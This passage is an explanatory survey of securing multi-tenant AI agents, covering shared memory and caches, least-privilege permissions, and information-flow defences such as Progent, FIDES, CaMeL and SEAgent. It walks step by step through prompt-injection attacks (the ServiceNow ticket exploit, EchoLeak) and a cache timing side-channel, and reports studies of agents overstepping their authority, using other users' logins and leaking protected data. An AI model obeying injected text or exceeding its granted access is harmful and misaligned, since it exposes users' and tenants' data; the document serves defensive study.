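Many agents save notes from one conversation to use in another, and these notes need a filter as much as invoices do. *Isolated but Exposed*, a 2026 survey of production systems, reports that the agent memory service Mem0 kept all users' notes in the same storage and separated them with filters on labels such as the user's ID.

A single search without the filter can undo this separation. In *Structured Belief State and the First Precision-Aware Benchmark for LLM Memory Retrieval* (2026), the AgentMemory system failed a test of isolation between users, and a later bug report identified a missing filter in its shared search code.

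*Whose Credential Is It?* (So, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured what can happen when a memory store has no such boundary. The researchers put 763 past logins from 99 simulated users into one store and gave agents tasks in apps such as Gmail and Amazon. For 84.7% of the apps that a task required, the five notes retrieved for the agent included another user's login. The researchers tried 54 ways of writing and searching the notes, and only dividing the store by user eliminated the problem.

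The agents rarely used the wrong login in these conditions. DeepSeek Flash did so in 0 of 60 runs with one style of note and 3 of 60 with another. To make the test harder, So and colleagues then replaced the user's own login with someone else's and presented it as the user's record. Seven models used that login in 80–94% of runs and changed the other person's account in up to 43%. In one run, an agent bought earbuds with another user's saved card and passed the benchmark's official check.

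Adding the owner's name to otherwise identical notes reduced the number of runs with misuse from 92 to 1 out of 305. Much of the misuse returned when the name was wrong, so the name has to come from a verified identity. So and colleagues recommend this labelling as a second layer behind access control. The host should store passwords and keep them out of the agent's memory.

The boundary must also cover background programs that process the notes. *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (2026) lists consolidation, publication, deletion and audit alongside storage and retrieval. For example, a nightly job that merges similar notes from all tenants could copy Alder Foods' prices into a note that the bakery's agent will read. Running the job separately for each tenant prevents this.

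Even within one tenant, a note that an agent saves can be right for one user and wrong for another. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li et al., 2026) gives the example of a hospital employee who uses "last year" to mean the past 12 months. The agent saves that meaning and later gives the wrong patient count to a colleague who means the calendar year. In tests with GPT-4o, such notes changed the results of 57–71% of later runs. The researchers chose notes and tasks likely to conflict, so ordinary use would probably produce fewer errors.

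Removing personal conventions from notes before saving them cut the rate from 57% to 6% in a simulated Slack workspace, but only from 71% to 33% for one hospital database. The hospital agent also saved program code, which could preserve a convention after rewriting had removed it from the text. A safer default is to keep notes private to each user and share one with colleagues only after someone has approved it for general use.

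### Caches shared between tenants

Services also save answers and calculations to avoid repeating work. If the accounting service stores answers under the text of the question alone, the bakery's clerk could ask "Which invoices are overdue?" and receive the answer for Alder Foods. Each entry's key should include the tenant, as well as the user's role or identity if colleagues have different permissions.

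The software that runs the model has a less obvious cache. It stores intermediate calculations for text it has processed, so that it can skip them when another request begins with the same text. As *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) explains, the software divides the text into blocks and calculates a key for each:

$$h_0 = H(\text{block}_0), \qquad h_j = H(h_{j-1}, \text{block}_j)$$

Here $H$ is a hash function, which turns text into a short identifier. The keys depend only on the text, so one tenant's request can reuse calculations from another's. The tenant doesn't receive the other's text, but can infer from the faster response that someone recently sent the same text.

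Sun and Xiao (2026) showed in *Where the Savings Go* that hiding the faster response isn't enough. When the software skips some work, every request waiting behind it also finishes sooner. An attacker can send a guess at the stored text along with several small requests and time the small ones. On one server running at up to half its capacity, a single attempt to detect stored texts of at least 256 tokens (words or parts of words) had a correct detection rate at least 98 percentage points higher than its false alarm rate.

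The attacker has to guess the text exactly, from the beginning of the request, so the method can't simply read out an unknown contract. It is better suited to checking whether a competitor has submitted a particular document the attacker already has.

Commercial model providers limit their caches to one organisation, workspace or account. This protects the accounting service from the provider's other customers, but not its tenants from each other if they all share the service's account. Sun and Xiao recommend adding a different value, called a salt, to the cache keys of each group that needs isolation:

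$$h_0 = H(\text{salt}_{tenant}, \text{block}_0)$$

Each key depends on the one before it, so a different first key makes all the later ones different too. vLLM, a widely used program for running models, accepts a salt with each request, and the host can choose the salt based on the tenant in the token. With separate salts, tenants can no longer share any stored calculations, even those for the developers' standing instructions, which are the same for everyone.

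## Limiting the agent to less than the user may do

With the right token and a working database filter, the Alder Foods clerk's agent can do only what the clerk can do. That is still much more than the agent needs to answer one question. To find Harlow Supplies' overdue invoices, it needs to search only that supplier's records. The clerk can also open every other supplier's invoices, enter new ones and send email, and an instruction in Harlow's notes could cause the agent to use all of those rights.

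### Should an agent have all its user's rights?

*AI Agents Security*, a blog post about adding agents to business software, argues that an agent with exactly its user's access needs no further limit, because it can do no damage that the user couldn't also do. The service already checks what each user may do. If a shopper persuades a store's agent to look up a neighbour's orders, the service blocks the lookup, just as it would if the shopper edited the user ID in a web address. The service's security therefore doesn't depend on the model following instructions.

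Readers objected that an agent can do damage its user never would. One pointed out that another customer's product review could hijack a shopping agent. The post's author largely agreed, but separated risks to the user from risks to the system. For example, a caller who tricks a grandmother into buying gift cards creates a problem for her but not for her bank, which would have a problem if the caller could trick its teller.

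Michael Scott, the security chief at Immuta, which sells software for controlling access to data, would treat agents as lower-trust identities that don't inherit everything their users can access (Help Net Security, *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months*). Agents find ways to finish a task that weren't anticipated when the permissions were granted, and Scott wants those permissions to end when the work is done.

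The Harlow note is a test case for both views. Suppose the clerk is allowed to open 400 invoices, 12 of them from Harlow. The note tells the agent to email every invoice to an outside address and to enter a false invoice.

| The agent's rights | Invoices within reach | Can it send the email or enter the false invoice? |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the clerk may do | 400 | Yes |
| Everything the clerk may read | 400 | No |
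| Only what the question needs | 12 | No |

None of these agents can access another company's books, so giving them the same rights as their users protects the accounting service, but it doesn't protect Alder Foods. The blog post assumes that any harm falls on the user who caused it, which is true when the user typed the instruction, but here a supplier wrote it. The clerk could always have emailed 400 invoices to a stranger, but doing so would have taken hours and put the clerk's job at risk. Roles written for people rely on those deterrents, and an agent can send all the invoices in a minute.

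The post's shopping example gives the agent fewer rights than its rule allows. The agent can read the customer's orders and add items to the cart, while the customer can presumably also pay. The user's rights are a sound upper limit for any agent, but an agent that reads other people's text should have fewer by default.

### Overstepping without an attacker

Agents also use rights they don't need for the task, even when nobody is attacking them. Cao, Zeng and colleagues call this authorisation drift (*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, 2026). In their example, a user asks for a follow-up email. The agent could write it from the contact record it already has, but it also searches private sales records and a manager's mailbox to improve the draft.

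Their benchmark has 648 samples. Each offers a permitted way to finish the task and a tempting shortcut outside the agent's authority. Tool results contain details that make the shortcut look useful, but no instruction to take it. The researchers ran 13 models and counted a run as drift if the agent made any call listed as a violation for that sample.

The models that completed at least 90% of the tasks drifted in 43–61% of runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 drifted in 57%. The most common violation was collecting too much data, usually early in the run. Drift was rarely necessary, because for 86.18% of the tasks at least one run succeeded without it.

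These rates don't estimate how often agents overstep in ordinary work, because the researchers kept a sample only if trial runs by two models included a shortcut in at least two of eight attempts. The 13 models also don't include the strongest ones available in late 2026. But the agents overstepped because the tools accepted their calls, and a limit outside the model would have blocked them.

Making agents plan first was not a substitute for such a limit. With a separate planning step, drift by Qwen3.6-35B-A3B fell from 61% to 8% of runs, but its success rate in the runs without drift also fell, from 94% to 23%, so the agent was mostly failing rather than behaving better.

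### Working out what a task needs

A task limit adds a third set to the earlier formula:

$$A = E_{caller} \cap C_{agent} \cap P_{task}$$

Here $P_{task}$ contains the operations and records that the current task needs. Surapani and colleagues list places to apply such a limit: the tools offered to the model, each call and its arguments, the data that comes back, and any handoff. For the clerk's question, the host could offer only `search_invoices`, accept only Harlow as the supplier, and remove bank details from the results.

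If the assistant has a button labelled "Find overdue invoices", developers can write $P_{task}$ by hand. Determining $P_{task}$ is harder when the user types a request, because a program has to translate the text into permissions.

Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, trained a small language model to read a task description and predict which of 15 permissions the task requires. Noyan weighted the permissions by risk. Compared with granting all 15, limits based on the employee's department reduced the weighted total by 27.9%, and adding the task limit raised the reduction to 84.4%.

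The 84.4% includes permissions that the small model removed by mistake. In 21 of 100 test tasks, the agent lacked at least one permission it needed. Claude Haiku 4.5, given six examples instead of training, left out a needed permission in only 11 tasks but granted an unnecessary one in 42, compared with 23 for the small model. Before the experiment, Noyan had defined a usable system as one that leaves out needed permissions in fewer than 10% of tasks and reaches a precision of 0.90. Neither model met both conditions at any setting.

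### MiniScope

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) uses a solver to choose the agent's permissions, but the user makes the final decision. It builds on the OAuth scopes that many services already include in their tokens.

1. MiniScope reads a service's documentation and lists the operations that each scope allows.
2. It arranges the scopes in a hierarchy. If everything scope A allows is also allowed by scope B, A goes below B.
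3. The agent receives a request and submits a plan of the calls it intends to make.
4. The solver finds the cheapest set of scopes that covers the plan, taking into account what the user has already granted.
5. If the plan needs a new scope, MiniScope asks the user, who can allow it once, for this session or always, or refuse.
6. A program outside the agent checks every call against the granted scopes and attaches the real credential, which the agent never holds.

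A scope's cost is the number of operations it allows. If $x_v$ is 1 when the solver selects scope $v$ and 0 otherwise, the solver minimises

$$\sum_v \mathrm{cost}(v)\,x_v \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{v \text{ allows } i} x_v \ge 1 \text{ for every call } i$$

Suppose a plan lists suppliers and then invoices. A supplier scope allows 4 operations, an invoice scope allows 5, and a reporting scope allows 6, including both calls in the plan. The narrowest scopes for the two calls add up to 4 + 5 = 9 operations, so the solver chooses the reporting scope. Such overlaps are common. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 operations have more than one scope that can authorise them.

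Zhu and colleagues tested whether language models could choose the scopes instead of the solver, using invented requests for ten real applications, including Gmail and Slack. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the solver 70–83% of the time, and two open-weight models matched it 20–34% of the time. On tasks that used several applications, GPT-5's choices allowed 12% more operations than necessary, and Qwen3's allowed more than twice as many as necessary. Newer models may do better, but the solver is also faster. MiniScope added 1–6% to running time, while tasks that used several applications took about 20 seconds instead of 5 when GPT-5 chose the scopes.

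The solver also showed that four ChatGPT connectors and two Claude connectors requested more permissions than their functions needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector offered only functions for reading messages, but its permissions also allowed changing and deleting them.

The number of confirmation prompts depends on the user. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, users had to confirm 18–60% of requests. The simulated users were either a language model or programs that followed fixed habits, so real people might answer differently.

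MiniScope does not restrict what an agent does within a scope it already has. If an email tells the agent to delete the message after replying, deletion needs a new scope, so the user sees a prompt and can refuse. But if the email tells the agent to send its reply to a different address, the existing permission to send mail covers that. The solver also finds the minimum permissions for whatever plan the agent submits, even if hostile text has changed the plan. Zhu and colleagues did not measure how many attacks MiniScope stops.

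### Progent and rules on arguments

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, limit the arguments of a call as well as the tool. If the clerk asks the agent to find Harlow's overdue invoices and send a reminder, the rules might be:

```text
allow search_invoices when supplier == "Harlow Supplies"
allow send_email when to == "accounts@harlow.example"
```

An ordinary program checks every call against the rules and blocks any call that no rule covers. It applies rules that forbid a call before rules that allow one. An agent under these rules can't email the invoices to a stranger, even though the clerk can.

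A language model writes the initial rules from the user's request, before the agent has read anything else. Some tasks then need changes. In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to do whatever Alice's email requests, and the email asks for a summary on Slack. After a tool call, a model that has not seen the result decides whether new rules might be necessary. If so, a model that has seen the result writes them. A solver then compares $S$, the set of calls the old rules allow, with $S'$, the set the new rules allow. If

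$$S' \subseteq S$$

the change only narrows the agent's rights, and Progent applies it. Anything else is an expansion, which needs approval. Only 6% of updates in the tests were expansions.

The latest version, from May 2026, reports these results on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, Slack and office tasks with planted instructions:

| Arrangement | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
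| No defence | 39.9% |
| Initial rules, never updated | 2.5% |
| Updated rules, with every expansion approved automatically | 1.0% |
| Updated rules, with a careful person reviewing them | 0% |

The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. On another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, automatic approval reduced the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded involved attack tools with names and descriptions closely resembling those of legitimate tools.

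The main tests used GPT-4o, an old model that is easy to hijack. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded 6.8% of the time without a defence and 0.5% of the time with Progent, so the rules also helped a more resistant model. The tests left out two attacks that steer the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel, because no permission rule can distinguish a bad choice from a good one.

### Private data in a permitted call

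The rule for Harlow's reminder fixes the recipient but not the text, so the agent could still include another supplier's prices. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of leak in *The Claws in Plain Sight*. Their agent had to prepare a product offer through a tool. It could see a customer's age, gender, income bracket and occupation but was not authorised to pass them on. In most sessions, a memo claimed with varying force that the tool needed these details.

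The researchers ran 24 sessions with each of five models, varying the memo and the privacy rule. In 60 of the 120 sessions, the agent copied at least one protected detail into the tool's arguments. In those 60 sessions, it leaked an average of 3.25 of the four details.

| Privacy rule in the prompt | Sessions that leaked, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| Use only the data the task needs | 18 |
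| Do not send these four details | 14 |
| Do not send them, whatever a memo says | 8 |

The 40 leaks in the 90 sessions with a stated rule are better evidence of disobedience, because without a rule the model may not have known that the details were private. Under the strictest rule, the three Claude models leaked in 8 of 18 sessions, and neither DeepSeek model leaked. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest overall rate, with 5 leaks in 24 sessions, but the software could read arguments from only 14 of its responses and might have missed other leaks. Each combination of model, memo and rule ran only once, so the results can't be used to rank the models. The customers were invented, and the researchers captured the arguments without sending them anywhere.

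A tool permission usually specifies whether an agent may call a tool, not which facts it may put in each field. Dong and colleagues propose a program that checks where each value came from, where it is going and for what purpose. In a small test, it blocked all 21 forbidden calls and allowed all 3 permitted ones. It recognises exact values and conversions that developers have registered, so a paraphrase could get past it. Developers can prevent more leaks by not giving the model details the task doesn't need, and by removing free-text fields where it might put them.

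### Can a model that has read hostile text choose its own permissions?

A policy-writing model can safely propose permissions but shouldn't be able to grant them. Progent's subset test enforces this if someone trustworthy decides whether to expand permissions. If the host approves every expansion automatically, the test no longer guarantees this, and the 1.0% attack success rate depends on the model not following the injected instructions. Three attacks aimed at the model raised that rate only slightly, which is encouraging but doesn't show that other attacks would fail.

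Narrowing a rule can also cause harm. If a rule allows email to anyone, a hostile note could cause the model to narrow it to the attacker's address. The solver would accept the change because it adds no permissions, but the agent could no longer email the right person. Specific initial rules reduce this risk.

Noyan's classifier sets all permissions in advance from the task description, so it doesn't read tool results. But if the clerk pastes a supplier's email into the request, the supplier has written part of that description. Noyan warns that the classifier will grant too much access if the description is poisoned. The host should derive permissions only from what the clerk typed and treat pasted text as data.

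In the remaining tasks, such as Alice's email, the permissions the agent needs become clear only after it reads someone else's text. A host that tracks who wrote that text can judge a request to expand the agent's permissions better than a host that checks only the proposed rule. A program outside the model should write the approval request, as with a change of bank details.

### Elastic Least Privilege

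*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes letting an agent gain rights during a task, but with a penalty that the agent can see. The paper responds partly to *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026), in which 6 of 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool in more than 30% of cases.

The agent starts with a small set of rights, the baseline. Its owner sets an envelope, which is the most it can obtain without a change of policy. A program outside the model lends it further rights for a limited time and charges them to a budget that refills gradually. The price per minute is

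$$\rho = s \sum_g h_g\,w_g$$

where $g$ runs over the borrowed rights. The weight $w_g$ might be 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The factor $h_g$ starts at 1 and rises when the agent makes repeated requests. The multiplier $s$ rises as the session approaches a forbidden combination, called the ceiling. The paper's main example forbids combining untrusted text, sensitive data and a way to send data out or change something. A session with one of these has $s = 1.5$, a session with two has $s = 3$, and no budget can buy the third. A session keeps these properties even after the agent returns the rights that caused them.

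In the paper's worked example, a coding agent has read public bug reports, which count as untrusted text. Permission to read the project's code uses 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute. Adding permission to write gives the agent a way to change something, so the rate rises to 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute. Over 20 minutes, an agent that starts with read access, adds write access for six minutes and then gives it up uses 93 units, compared with 240 if it holds both permissions throughout.

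The researchers then simulate an injected instruction to collect private code and publish it. The agent borrows read access to eight private repositories before the price stops it from getting a ninth. It loses all eight when the budget runs out, but by then it has held each for at least 11 minutes, long enough to read a great deal. The ceiling prevents publication because it blocks a session that has handled private code from writing to a public project.

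These figures illustrate the design and don't come from tests with a real agent. Parkinson and colleagues don't yet know whether models will respond to the prices. The ceiling would also block much of the accounting assistant's ordinary work. To answer a supplier's query, the agent has to read the supplier's text, look up private invoices and send an email, and the ceiling forbids combining these three actions. The owner would have to approve each reply as an exception, or a trusted program would have to pass a cleaned-up version of the query to a separate session.

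### Blocked tasks and users who approve everything

Tight permissions cause interruptions. If Noyan's error rates apply, an assistant that handles 1,000 tasks a day will lack a permission it needs for between 110 and 210 of them. Each of those tasks will either fail or require another approval from the user.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably harmless, so Anthropic commissioned an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command partway through a session. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing these prompts. Even so, Progent's perfect score with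 human review requires a much more attentive reviewer than most of these testers, so its results with automatic approval are the safer guide.

Approval prompts can also be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A clerk who sees `send_email` and a block of code has the same difficulty.

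Anthropic now uses a classifier to check most actions instead of asking the user. In the experiment, it blocked all but 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), far more than the testers did. At Anthropic, it also stopped Claude from using a full administrator role when someone had asked for read-only access to billing. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems. A classifier can replace many approval prompts, but the fixed limits have to stay in place for the cases it misses.

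People pay more attention to larger requests. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that practitioners care whether an action matches what they wanted and whether they can undo it. These findings support asking the clerk to approve one fixed list instead of each invoice. The host could then turn the approved list into Progent-style rules on recipients and invoice numbers.

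The clerk doesn't need to review every remaining gap in the agent's permissions. If the agent lacks permission to read another Harlow invoice, the host can grant it automatically, because the clerk may read the invoice and Harlow is part of the task. If the agent tries to send data to a new address, the host should stop and ask the clerk.

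## When the injected text comes from someone with fewer rights than the user

When an agent has its caller's rights, an attacker gains more by targeting a caller with more rights. An employee with little access can therefore gain more by writing something that a colleague with more access will open, such as a support ticket or an expense claim.

### The Now Assist ticket

In November 2025, AppOmni described how Aaron Costello used a support ticket to misdirect an administrator's agent in Now Assist, ServiceNow's family of AI agents. Costello also found the account-linking flaw CVE-2025-12420, but in the support ticket attack ServiceNow had identified every user correctly.

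Costello created a user who could open tickets but not read other people's. Costello also deployed two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents where only an administrator could use them. One reads and summarises incident tickets to categorise them. The other can read, create and update many kinds of record, including tickets.

1. The low-privilege user opened ticket INC0000002 and hid an instruction in its description. The instruction was to copy the contents of another ticket, INC0000001, into this one, with help from other agents if necessary.
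2. The administrator asked the categorising agent to process the new ticket, and the agent read the description.
3. The platform found the record-managing agent, which had the tools for the job.
4. Using the administrator's rights, the agents read INC0000001 and wrote its contents into INC0000002.
5. The low-privilege user opened their own ticket and read the contents of the other one.

No access rule failed, because the administrator could read the first ticket and edit the second. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got an agent to give a malicious user the administrator role and, where the system could send email, to email the contents of records outside the system.

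The agents cooperated through agent discovery, which lets them call each other even if nobody has placed them in the same workflow. Discovery requires a model that supports it, two agents on the same team, and a setting that makes the second agent discoverable. All three conditions held by default. When someone publishes agents to the same chat channel, ServiceNow groups them into a team and makes them discoverable. An administrator can therefore unintentionally connect an agent that reads other people's text to one that edits records.

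According to AppOmni, ServiceNow confirmed that this behaviour was intended and updated its documentation. Customers can change every setting involved, but AppOmni found that most administrators don't know about the components behind discovery, so few are likely to change the defaults.

AppOmni recommends four precautions:

- Require a person to confirm each use of a tool that changes records or sends email.
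- Leave off the system property that overrides this supervision. If it is on, an agent with one autonomous tool runs all its tools autonomously.
- Divide agents into teams that each handle one task, so that an agent that reads tickets can't find one that edits records.
- Monitor agents for actions that don't fit the original task. AppOmni sells a product that does this.

Separate teams would have stopped this attack without anyone noticing it. Supervision depends on the administrator reading the approval prompt, which users often don't do. Neither measure deals with a single agent that needs both abilities. If an administrator asks an agent to find related tickets and link them, the agent needs permission to read and edit many tickets.

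### EchoLeak and authors outside the company

An attacker doesn't need an account to inject a hostile instruction. EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), discovered by the security company Aim Security, used an email from outside an organization to target Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to the organization's internal content. *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study, describes it in its subtitle as the first real-world "zero-click" prompt injection exploit in a production system.

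*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) explains how Copilot followed instructions in an attacker's email, retrieved internal data, and encoded it in an outgoing request that the attacker could observe. The attacker needed no privileges and no action from the victim. Microsoft rated the severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft fixed the service and reported no known attacks on customers.

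Limiting Copilot to its user's rights would not have been enough to prevent the theft, because the user could have access to the stolen data even though the sender did not.

### A rule that includes the authors' rights

A stricter rule would close this gap: an action may use only rights held by the caller and by every author whose text influenced it. If $W$ is the set of those authors and $E_w$ is the entitlement of author $w$, the agent's authority becomes

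$$A = E_{caller} \cap C_{agent} \cap P_{task} \cap \bigcap_{w \in W} E_w$$

Surapani and colleagues propose something close to this rule. At each tool call, they would check what authority the user has delegated and whether the text that prompted the call is allowed to trigger it.

Suppose the administrator asks the agent to categorise INC0000002, and only support staff may set a ticket's category. Once the description has entered the model's input, it could influence any later call:

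| Next action | Administrator may do it | Ticket's author may do it | Result under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read INC0000001 | Yes | No | Refused |
| Give the author the administrator role | Yes | No | Refused |
| Search other tickets for the same fault | Yes | No | Refused |
| Set the category of INC0000002 | Yes | No | Refused |

The first two refusals stop the attack, but the other two block legitimate work. People open tickets to get help from someone with more rights, so a strict version of the rule would make a helpdesk agent nearly useless. The rule is even more restrictive when the text comes from outside the organization. If a customer emailed to ask for a meeting, the agent couldn't check the user's calendar, because the customer has no right to see it.

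The administrator can recover some of this work by approving the proposed category, which then depends on the administrator's decision instead of the ticket author's. The approval should cover only that action, because declaring the whole ticket trustworthy would also mark its hidden instruction as trusted. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a system called Prudentia that separates permission to trust data from approval to perform an action.

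The order of events also matters. If the administrator gives the ticket numbers INC0000001 and INC0000002 and asks for a comparison, the host can open both tickets before the model reads either, so the text in INC0000002 has had no influence on the decision to open INC0000001.

### Labels that follow the text

Information-flow control uses a cautious approximation of the rule because no program can reliably identify which words caused a call. It labels each piece of data and assumes that everything in the model's input influenced its output.

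*SPA* (2026) distinguishes between confidentiality labels, which keep sensitive data away from people who aren't allowed to see it, and integrity labels, which stop untrustworthy data from influencing actions that require better evidence.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft. In its most detailed form, a confidentiality label lists everyone who may read the data, and an integrity label lists everyone who could have written it. When the model combines two texts, the result may go only to people who could read both, but anyone who could have written either is a possible author:

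| Text | Permitted readers | Possible writers |
|---|---|---|
| INC0000001 | Support staff | Support staff |
| INC0000002 | Support staff and the attacker | The attacker |
| Anything based on both | Support staff | Support staff and the attacker |

These labels could support the rule on authors' rights. If two texts have possible writers $W_1$ and $W_2$, then

$$\bigcap_{w \in W_1 \cup W_2} E_w = \left(\bigcap_{w \in W_1} E_w\right) \cap \left(\bigcap_{w \in W_2} E_w\right)$$

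so reading another text can reduce the agent's rights but never increase them.

FIDES doesn't calculate this intersection. It labels each text as trusted or untrusted, and one of its example policies blocks consequential actions that untrusted text could have influenced. Another blocks sending data anywhere that someone without permission could read it. Either policy would have stopped the agent from copying INC0000001 into the attacker's ticket. The second would not have stopped it from giving the attacker the administrator role, because that action discloses no data.

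Assuming that every input influences every output causes what *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls label explosion. After an agent has read a few dozen messages, every output has every label, so the labels no longer distinguish one output from another.

FIDES avoids some of this by keeping untrusted text out of the main model's input. The host stores the ticket's description in a variable, and the main model sees only the variable's name. The main model can pass the variable to a tool or ask a second model, which has no tools, a question about its contents. The host can restrict the answer to yes or no, or to an item on a fixed list. If the answer must be one of the helpdesk's eight categories, the ticket's author can influence at most $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits of it. The author might get the ticket into the wrong queue, but can't use a category name to send the main model an instruction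 to open INC0000001.

### A plan written before the agent reads anything

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, also uses a second model without tools, but it fixes the sequence of actions in advance. For the ticket, it would work like this:

1. A planning model receives the administrator's request and the tool descriptions. It writes a short program that reads the ticket, gets a category from the second model and saves it.
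2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. The second model reads the description and returns a category.
4. The interpreter tags the category with its sources and permitted readers, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains. Before each call, a policy checks the tags on the call's arguments and allows or refuses it.

The description can change the category, but it can't add a step that opens INC0000001.

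Injected text can still do harm by changing a value that the plan uses. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, tested CaMeL in a simulated smart home. The owner asked it to give a daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. An attacker's text in the message supplied a different ID, and CaMeL gave the attacker access while still following its plan. A policy that refused any ID from a message would block this attack, but it would also refuse the daughter's real ID.

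The policies in step 4 are therefore essential. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that with the policies off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded when CaMeL used the model MiMo-v2.5. With the policies on, every attack failed, but CaMeL completed far fewer legitimate tasks. Developers also have to write the policies correctly for each tool, whereas a single rule about labels applies everywhere.

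Some tasks give a file's author control of the agent by design. In two of the trials without policies, the user asked CaMeL to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a loop that turned each instruction in the file into a tool call. Tracking can identify the file as untrusted but can't determine how much authority the user meant to give its author. Under the rule on authors' rights, the agent would carry out only the instructions that the author could have carried out alone. If the file were a supplier's bill, the agent would refuse to pay it even if the user wanted it paid.

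### How much useful work these systems block

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, which Progent's developers also used. An ordinary agent carried out 152 injected tasks. With FIDES and its policies, the agent carried out none, after the researchers excluded cases that the benchmark had misjudged or that broke no policy. The agents completed these shares of the legitimate tasks when nobody was attacking:

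| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no policies | Ordinary agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Hiding untrusted text in variables recovered some of the lost tasks in every group except travel. Many travel tasks used tools that the policies allowed anyway, so the variables only gave GPT-4o another way to make mistakes. With o1, a stronger model at the time, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Many of the banking failures were intended, because those tasks asked the agent to follow instructions in a file.

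A more detailed policy can block less of the agent's work. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compared two policies on AgentDojo, again with GPT-4o. Under the FIDES policy, the agent completed 33.2% of its tasks, and 0.6% of attacks succeeded. Under a policy that tracked the origin of data more closely, the agent completed 62.5% of its tasks, and 0.9% of attacks succeeded. With only the benchmark's built-in defence, the agent completed 83.7%, but 14.1% of attacks succeeded. Most services would reasonably prefer the second policy, which nearly doubles the number of completed tasks for a small rise in successful attacks.

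CaMeL reduces task completion less with newer models. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran it on 112 industrial maintenance tasks that required several agents. Across five models, it reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the average reduction was 13.4 points. The agents usually failed because they discovered partway through that they needed a step missing from the plan. These runs used no policies on the data in tool calls, so a service that added them would probably complete even fewer tasks.

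A 13-point loss is easier to justify for an administrator's agent that reads strangers' messages than for a clerk's read-only assistant. Developers can also choose by task, since a fixed plan suits sorting tickets into eight categories but not investigating an unfamiliar fault.

### Mandatory access control

In January 2026, Ji and colleagues proposed SEAgent, a simpler form of tracking. It uses mandatory access control, in which a central policy that the agent can't change limits what can happen. Instead of individual pieces of text, SEAgent labels the tools, agents and document stores, and it draws a graph of how information moves among them during a run.

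Each policy describes a path through the graph. One policy blocks a tool that writes data or runs a program if the tool's effects are at least moderately sensitive and unfiltered outside text has already entered the path. Another prevents an unverified agent from using a sensitive tool, even if it asks a trusted agent to make the call. When a path matches a policy, the system can block the call, allow it or ask the user.

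SEAgent stopped every attack on two benchmarks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent. On AgentDojo, 39.14% of attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent. On a third benchmark, API-Bank, SEAgent blocked no legitimate tasks that used one or two tools and 5.13% of those that used three or more. The two false alarms each followed a Wikipedia lookup, which was labeled untrusted.

These results don't show that SEAgent avoids the losses seen with FIDES. Ji and colleagues measured security and usefulness on different benchmarks, and API-Bank may contain fewer tasks that act on a stranger's text. They also tested usefulness with several agents, but with the policies switched off. Their only evidence that SEAgent protects against confused deputies is one worked example, in which a malicious search agent asks a smart-lock agent to open a door.

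SEAgent's labels also have only two levels of trust, and each label applies to a whole tool. A tool that reads tickets has the same label whether an administrator or the attacker wrote the ticket. If developers label the ticket system as internal, the policy on outside text doesn't apply to INC0000002. If they label it as external and unfiltered, the agent can't make sensitive changes after reading anyone's ticket, including an administrator's. Fixed labels make decisions predictable and easy to audit, but they can't account for each author's rights.

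When no policy matches, SEAgent allows the call. This reduces false alarms but departs from Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, so a tool with a missing or wrong label may go unprotected.

### Handoffs that lose the requester's limits

Rights can narrow at each handoff only if the requester's limits travel with the task.

In *EAIR* (October 2026), Ma, Shukla and colleagues tested ten models in 90 simulated episodes. An employee asked an assistant an ordinary planning question about a person, project or security matter. The assistant could search only a public directory, so it consulted a specialist agent in HR, finance or security. The specialist could open the full record, including details the employee had no right to see. Nobody injected any text, and the employee didn't ask for private information.

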